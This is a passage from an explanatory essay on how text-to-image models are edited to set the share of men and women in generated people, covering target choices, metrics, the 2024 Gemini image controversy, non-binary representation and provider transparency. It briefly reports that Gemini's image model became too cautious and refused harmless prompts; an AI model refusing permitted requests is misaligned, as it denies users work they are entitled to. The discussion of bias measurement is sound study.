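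Sim and colleagues also found that fewer than 5% of their participants preferred reversing the real proportions. Most participants chose either an accurate mix or a more balanced one, so these results are more compatible with an even split than the other survey's are.

People's estimates of the share of men in an occupation can differ from official figures. Participants in the survey by Richter and colleagues estimated that 24% of nurses and 82% of firefighters are men, while the labour statistics give 13% and 92%. If generated images also influence such estimates, a service could shift its users' idea of reality and then satisfy them with images that match it. Richter and colleagues list this kind of feedback as a question for future research.

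Matching images to official figures still requires choosing which definition of an occupation, which country and which year to use. Women are 31% of chief executives in American labour statistics but run only about 10% of Fortune 500 companies. They are 48% of scientists, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. A deeper objection is that today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion, so images that copy it may help to keep it that way.

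The third target is the proportion of men and women that a model produces for "a person". Wang and colleagues use this target in their edit to the images of mathematicians. It is appealing because the word "mathematician" no longer affects the sex of the person shown, and nobody has to choose a number or collect statistics.

But the share of women depends heavily on the phrase and the model, so whoever picks the phrase also affects the share, perhaps without knowing it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested four neutral phrases on two commercial models, with 400 images for each phrase and model. In Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the share of women was between 86.5% and 99.5% for all four phrases. In GPT Image 1.5, it ranged from 0.8% for "a human being" to 72.5% for "someone".

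The share of men in generated images can also differ from the share in the training pictures. Men and women were equally common in AlDahoul and colleagues' sample of faces from Stable Diffusion's training data, but 65% of the people Stable Diffusion XL generated for "a photo of a person" were men.

The choice of target also changes how an edit scores. A model that matched the workforce exactly would have a Δ of 0.56 for programmers and 0.74 for nurses if the test's target were an even split, which looks about as bad as an unedited model. If the target were 22% women, a model that drew 50% would have a Δ of

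$$\frac{|0.22-0.50|}{0.22}=1.27 \quad\text{counting women, or}\quad \frac{|0.78-0.50|}{0.78}=0.36 \quad\text{counting men.}$$

With an uneven target, Δ therefore depends on which sex one counts. A difference in percentage points, here 28 either way, avoids the problem.

### Prompts that leave nothing to choose

A target makes sense only when the prompt leaves the figure's sex open. Lin and colleagues build this condition into their definition of fairness, which sets one requirement for neutral prompts and another for explicit ones, such as "a photo of a female doctor":

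$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{man}\mid\text{neutral})}{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{woman}\mid\text{neutral})}\approx 1, \qquad \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{requested sex}\mid\text{explicit})}{P_{\text{original}}(\text{requested sex}\mid\text{explicit})}\approx 1 .$$

Some prompts determine gender without containing a gender word. All the signers of the American Declaration of Independence were men, yet "a signer of the Declaration of Independence" would count as neutral under a rule that checks only for words such as "male" and "female". A lookup table like the one in Fair Diffusion could lead to the same mistake, because "firefighter" would match in "a London firefighter in 1850" just as it would in a prompt about the present. In other cases, the historical setting should change the proportion without excluding either gender. A prompt for a doctor in 1900 should produce mostly men, but an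 occasional woman would not be an error.

Google ran into this problem in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini app began creating images of people. The app showed users pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War with an ethnic mix that the real army did not have. Google paused the generation of people, and its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

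He said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one type of person. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said prompts that specify the person, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", or a particular cultural or historical context should have produced exactly what they described. Over time, the model also became too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

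The controversy was mainly about ethnicity, but an edit to sex would fail in the same way if a service applied it to every prompt. With "a person" as the reference, concept algebra would push some portraits of Henry VIII toward showing a woman. The algorithm doesn't check whether a mixture makes sense, so a person or a program that can interpret the prompt has to decide that before the edit. The case is not evidence against showing a range of people when the prompt asks for football players or dog walkers, and Raghavan continued to defend that aim.

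### Whether an androgynous figure represents anyone

Each of the three targets divides the figures into men and women. The androgynous nurses suggest another possibility, in which the figure's sex is unclear. This could suit a safety leaflet or an instruction manual, where the worker's sex is irrelevant.

It is much less clear that such figures represent non-binary people, whose gender is neither simply male nor simply female. Gender identity isn't visible in a face, and a non-binary person may look to others like a man, a woman or neither. The edit that produced the nurses used no information about non-binary people. Using such figures to represent them would suggest that they all share one look.

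Experiments on another group give some reason for this worry. AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six generated portraits of Middle Eastern men, then asked what percentage of such men have beards. Participants who saw six bearded men gave higher estimates than people who saw no portraits, and those who saw men with varied facial hair gave lower ones. A uniform set of androgynous portraits labelled "non-binary" might similarly affect beliefs about non-binary people, although nobody in these studies tested this.

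Leaving non-binary people out also has a downside. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites work by Ghosh and Caliskan on Stable Diffusion, in which pictures of "a person" most resembled those of light-skinned Western men and least resembled those of non-binary and non-Western people. They compared the model's pictures for a neutral prompt with its pictures for prompts that named a group. This shows which groups the model's default picture of a person resembles, but not whether its pictures of non-binary people are good.

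In their surveys of users' preferences, Richter and colleagues asked only about proportions of men and women, and Sim and colleagues varied only the ratio of women to men. Neither survey can show whether non-binary people would want androgynous figures, a wider variety of figures or some way to describe themselves. A developer who wants to represent non-binary people would have to ask them.

### Who sets the number

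Friedrich and colleagues argue that users should choose. They write that fairness has no universal definition and that training a separate model for each definition would be impractical. An adjustable edit lets one model serve many definitions and gives users some of the control held by the few companies that can afford to train such models. But many people will never change a setting, so the default will usually determine the mix of men and women in their pictures. People who later see those pictures in an advertisement or a textbook have no say in the setting.

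The same mathematics can make the mix of men and women more balanced or more skewed, depending on the chosen target. Friedrich and colleagues state that their method can shift a bias in any direction. In UCE, the desired ratio is an input, which Gandikota and colleagues describe setting to "any desired probability". Changing it from 0.5 to 0.95 would instruct the program to increase the skew for every occupation below 0.95. In concept algebra, using "a man" as the reference should turn a mixed group of mathematicians into men.

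A provider could shift the proportion of men and women without users noticing. An edit to the weights leaves the prompt unchanged and adds no time per picture, and Friedrich and colleagues point out that their lookup table can run automatically inside a deployed service. A user could not detect the shift from a single picture, and would need to count about 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% men at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, the user could not tell whether the training data or a deliberate edit caused the skew, because users of a closed service have no unedited version for comparison.

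Changes to the prompt can be easier to spot. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, saw OpenAI alter their prompts before DALL·E 3 drew the pictures. They suggest this may explain why the model favoured women. The changes may have overcorrected an imbalance towards men. In one set of images, every data scientist was a woman.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrites users' prompts, which can include specifying attributes of the people depicted that the user left out. The bias section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the gender mix in the newer model's images with that of DALL·E 3 and reports more variety, although some skew remained.

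OpenAI's later cards also describe filters. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card (April 2026) describes classifiers that can block a request, others that can block an uploaded picture, and a final check of the result before the user sees it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) states that the newer service builds on the same foundations. These filters determine which pictures a user may receive, not how many of the people in them are women.

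In Google's explanation of the Gemini failure, Raghavan was candid about the result but did not say how the tuning worked, what mix of people it aimed for or which prompts triggered it. Richter and colleagues argue that designers who depart from what users expect should make their value judgements explicit. A provider could do this by publishing its target proportion of men and women, the kinds of prompt the target applies to, and counts of men and women in images made with and without the edit.
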